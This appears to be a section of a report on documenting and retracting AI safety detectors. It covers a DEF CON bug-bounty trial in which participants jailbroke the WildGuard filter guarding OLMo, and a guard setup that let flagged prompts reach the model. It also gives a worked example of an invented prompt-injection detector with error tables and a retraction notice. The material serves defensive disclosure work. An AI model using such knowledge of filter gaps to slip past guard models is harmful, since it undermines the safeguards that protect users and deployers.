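Publishers can't anticipate every failure, so some researchers want a formal way for users to report them. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, while the guard model WildGuard filtered its prompts and responses.

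The organizers deliberately exaggerated the claims in the system's model card, and participants could earn money by showing that the system didn't live up to them. Participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged each report on its importance, its evidence and whether it contradicted the card, and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. A typical participant had found a single prompt that got past WildGuard, but the card didn't promise that the filter would catch everything. What the panel wanted was evidence of a systematic failure. Suppose a card states that a filter misses 5% of attacks:

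- One missed attack is consistent with the claim.
- If a tester tries 40 attacks written as poems and the filter misses eight, the chance of a result at least that bad is about 0.07% if the true rate for such attacks is 5%. The card is almost certainly wrong about poems.
- If the tester tried 1,000 attacks and reported only the eight worst misses, the report proves nothing, because 5% of 1,000 is 50.

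The last case is why the organizers' software recorded every prompt and response. Spot checks of these records showed that some participants had drawn conclusions their own data didn't support.

During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. By the end of the day, it had stopped paying for single jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel refused his single prompts, and again when it stopped those payments. But he learned to assemble systematic evidence and left with $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments.

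OLMo's model card could be read as supporting its use for legal advice, but a policy researcher showed that the model invented some of the advice it readily gave. The panel changed the card to rule out that use. According to McGregor and colleagues, publishers usually claim that a model suits almost everything and then forbid individual uses as they go wrong. Publishers could instead list the uses they have evidence for and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two approaches is probably best.

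A short list of supported uses makes reports easier for a student to handle. McGregor and colleagues advise any organization that can't judge reports about a use to exclude that use. A student whose model card covers only English emails can answer a complaint about Hindi text messages in one sentence.

The trial also uncovered a fault that no model card would have listed. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than refusing automatically, so OLMo could still answer the prompt. The panel discovered this more permissive setting only while processing reports. A report about a guard model therefore needs to record the guard's verdict as well as the final response. Otherwise, the publisher may try to fix a filter that worked.

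The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can produce useful reports with help, but weaker evidence about how much reporting improves ordinary cards. The organizers had made the card easy to contradict, and specialists coached participants in person. The corrections went into documentation written for the event, and in March 2026 the limitations section of WildGuard's public card still began with a vague disclaimer.

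Publishing a detector's flaws can help attackers as well as deployers. McGregor and colleagues leave open what publishers should disclose and when, and Luccioni and colleagues accept a delay when disclosure could cause further harm. Secrecy protects a downloadable detector less than a hosted one, because attackers can run their own copy and try as many prompts as they like. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the miss rate for a type of attack immediately and hold back the exact prompts for a fixed period. Deployers need the rate to decide whether to add another check, but few need a working attack. The delay can't be indefinite, because other researchers have to be able to verify the claim.

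### A worked example

The following example combines parts of these proposals. Two students publish Lantern, an invented detector of prompt injection, in January 2026. Their card begins with its scope:

> Lantern checks English emails and web pages for planted instructions before a language model reads them. It processes up to 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts need to be split. We have not tested it on other languages, code or agent logs, or against attackers who have a copy of it. It should not be the only safeguard for a model that can send messages or spend money.

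Next comes an error table for version 1.0, with a fixed threshold of 0.80:

| Test set | Attacks missed | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English emails, similar to the training data | 48 of 400 (12%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| English web pages, similar to the training data | 54 of 300 (18%) | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |
| English support tickets, unlike the training data | 70 of 200 (35%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
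| Other languages | Not tested | Not tested |

The students add that if one email in 1,000 contains an attack, only about 8% of Lantern's alarms will be correct. The support tickets are outside the stated scope, but the results on them show deployers how quickly performance falls on unfamiliar text. With 200 attacks, the margin of error on that 35% is about 7 percentage points.

In May, the students retrain Lantern and record the change:

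> For version 2.0 (May 4, 2026), we retrained the model on 9,000 more emails. This is a breaking change because scores are not comparable with those from version 1.0. The recommended threshold is now 0.65 instead of 0.80. On our email test, the new version misses 5% of attacks at 0.65, with 1% false positives, and 14% of attacks at 0.80. Of our 500 control texts, 41 now get a different verdict.

The entry gives both figures because a company that updated the model but kept its old threshold would miss slightly more attacks than before. The students rescore a fixed sample of control texts with every version, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended.

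In September, a user reports that version 2.0 misses many attacks in new emails. The students find that most of their test attacks were also in the new training data. They publish this notice at the top of the card:

| Part | Retraction notice, September 14, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What we retract | Our accuracy figures for version 2.0. The figures for version 1.0 still stand. |
| Reason | 370 of our 400 test attacks were also in the training data for version 2.0. On 300 new attacks, it missed 123 (41%), not 5%. Version 1.0 missed 39 (13%). |
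| What to do now | Keep your filter running. Switch to version 1.0 with a threshold of 0.80, and test it on your own emails. |
| Past verdicts | Treat emails that version 2.0 passed as unchecked. Scan them again if your model could act on them. |
| Timeline | On October 14, "main" will return to version 1.0. Programs that still use a threshold of 0.65 will then wrongly flag about 3% of harmless emails. |
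| Objections | Write to us by October 14. We will publish an answer within 15 days. |
| Later access | Version 2.0 stays in the repository's history. Researchers can load it by its full hash. |
| Derived models | We have written to the owners of three models based on version 2.0. |

Returning "main" to the old version avoids the biggest danger of deletion, because programs that don't pin a version will load a working filter when they next restart. Some programs will then apply the wrong threshold, but in this case that causes extra false alarms, which their users are likely to notice, rather than extra misses.

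People can read the notice, but software needs the same information in fields. Some data catalogs already store it that way. DataHub, a program that organizations use to catalog their datasets, has one record for deprecation and another for soft deletion, which hides a dataset from ordinary searches. The guide LNDS's *Deprecate datasets* describes a similar status in another data catalog, which warns people against using a dataset in new analyses but preserves it for reference. Hugging Face has some of the fields that Lantern would need:

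| Field | Lantern's entry | On Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Exists |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Exists |
| Base model | The model that the students fine-tuned | Exists |
| Test result | Recall of 88% on the email test, with the date | Exists |
| `new_version` | Empty, because the better version is in the same repository | Exists |
| Threshold of the test result | 0.80 | Proposed |
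| Revision tested | Full hash of version 1.0 | Proposed |
| Tested uses | English emails, English web pages | Proposed |
| Status | Retracted | Proposed |
| Revisions affected | Full hash of version 2.0 | Proposed |
| Notice | Link to the retraction notice | Proposed |
| Contact | The students' shared email address | Proposed |

The students could write all of this in the card's free text today, but software couldn't rely on finding it there. With the proposed fields, a loading library could check whether the revision it is about to load is on the list of affected revisions and print the notice if it is. Erfan and colleagues collected each model's current commit hash and base model through the hub's programming interface, so a program could already search for models derived from Lantern. Inventory generators would also have to copy the status field, or companies that screen models by inventory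 wouldn't see it.

Few model cards contain real information about risks, so a library that warned about every missing section would print a warning almost every time it loaded a model, and developers would learn to ignore the warnings. Retractions are rarer and more urgent. The library could print a message only for retracted revisions, giving the reason and the recommended replacement in one or two lines, and leave milder advice on the model's page. By default, it should still load the model, because blocking it could leave a running service without a filter.

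### Four recorded failures

The table below compares the proposals with four actual failures: Workado's use of an academic detector on marketing copy, Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective, the fake Privacy Filter's copied model card, and projects that rarely change their models. "Exposed" means an attentive user or outsider could have discovered the problem sooner. The ratings are judgments of what would have happened if the people involved had adopted the proposal.

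| Proposal | Use outside scope | Silent retraining | Copied card | Dependents that never update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset deprecation report | Missed | Exposed by versioned identifiers | Missed | Exposed in research, missed in products |
| Benchmark deprecation list | Exposed, if an outsider ran a test | Exposed by version numbers | Missed | Exposed to those who check the list |
| Ten requirements | Exposed | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
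| Safety card | Exposed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Flaw reports | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Machine-readable status | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed when the program next loads the model |

The proposals might not have stopped Workado, which had already ignored the word "academic" in the detector's name. A scope statement and an error table would have put the detector's 53.2% recall on non-academic text on its card, where customers' advisers, competitors and regulators could find it more easily. A status field wouldn't have helped, because the detector worked as intended and its creators had no reason to retract it.

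Silent retraining is the easiest of the four to prevent, because a publisher only has to number its versions and let users choose one. More documentation alone wouldn't have been enough. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published model cards and advice on thresholds, more than most companies offered for such services, but researchers still couldn't tell which model had produced a score. Pozzobon and colleagues' rescoring was in effect a flaw report, but it came more than two years after the original scores.

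The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's card almost word for word, so a better card would have made the fake more convincing. Chae and colleagues suggest that future systems attach a cryptographic signature to each card, which would let software check who wrote it. This could have exposed the copy if the hub had clearly warned users about missing signatures. The fake was instead dealt with through a security company's report.

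Honest copying is easier to deal with. A publisher who fine-tunes a guard model and keeps the original error rates probably doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The safety card's rules would require that publisher to rerun the tests and refer to the old card rather than copy its results. If a card lists a base model, the hub could help by marking inherited results as "measured on the base model".

Dependents that never update are the hardest to reach. Banyongrakkul and colleagues want hubs to standardize model versions and provide shared ways of validating models, which would make updates less risky for developers who already plan to make them. It wouldn't alert those who have forgotten that their product contains a model. How far Lantern's retraction spreads depends on how each user runs it:

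| How the user runs version 2.0 | What happens after the retraction |
|---|---|
| Loads "main" at each restart | Gets version 1.0 at the first restart after October 14 |
| Pins version 2.0, with a library that checks the status | Sees the notice at the next restart |
| Pins version 2.0, with an older library | Sees nothing |
| Runs a saved copy without internet access | Sees nothing |
| Uses a derived model from another publisher | Depends on that publisher |

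A voluntary mailing list would reach some of the users who see no warning, without requiring everyone to register before downloading. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that data repositories require a named contact for every dataset, and the same rule for models would at least give worried users someone to ask. For a server that runs an old copy offline, the only dependable check is for its owner to score a small set of recent, labeled examples every few months and compare the misses with the figures on the original model card.
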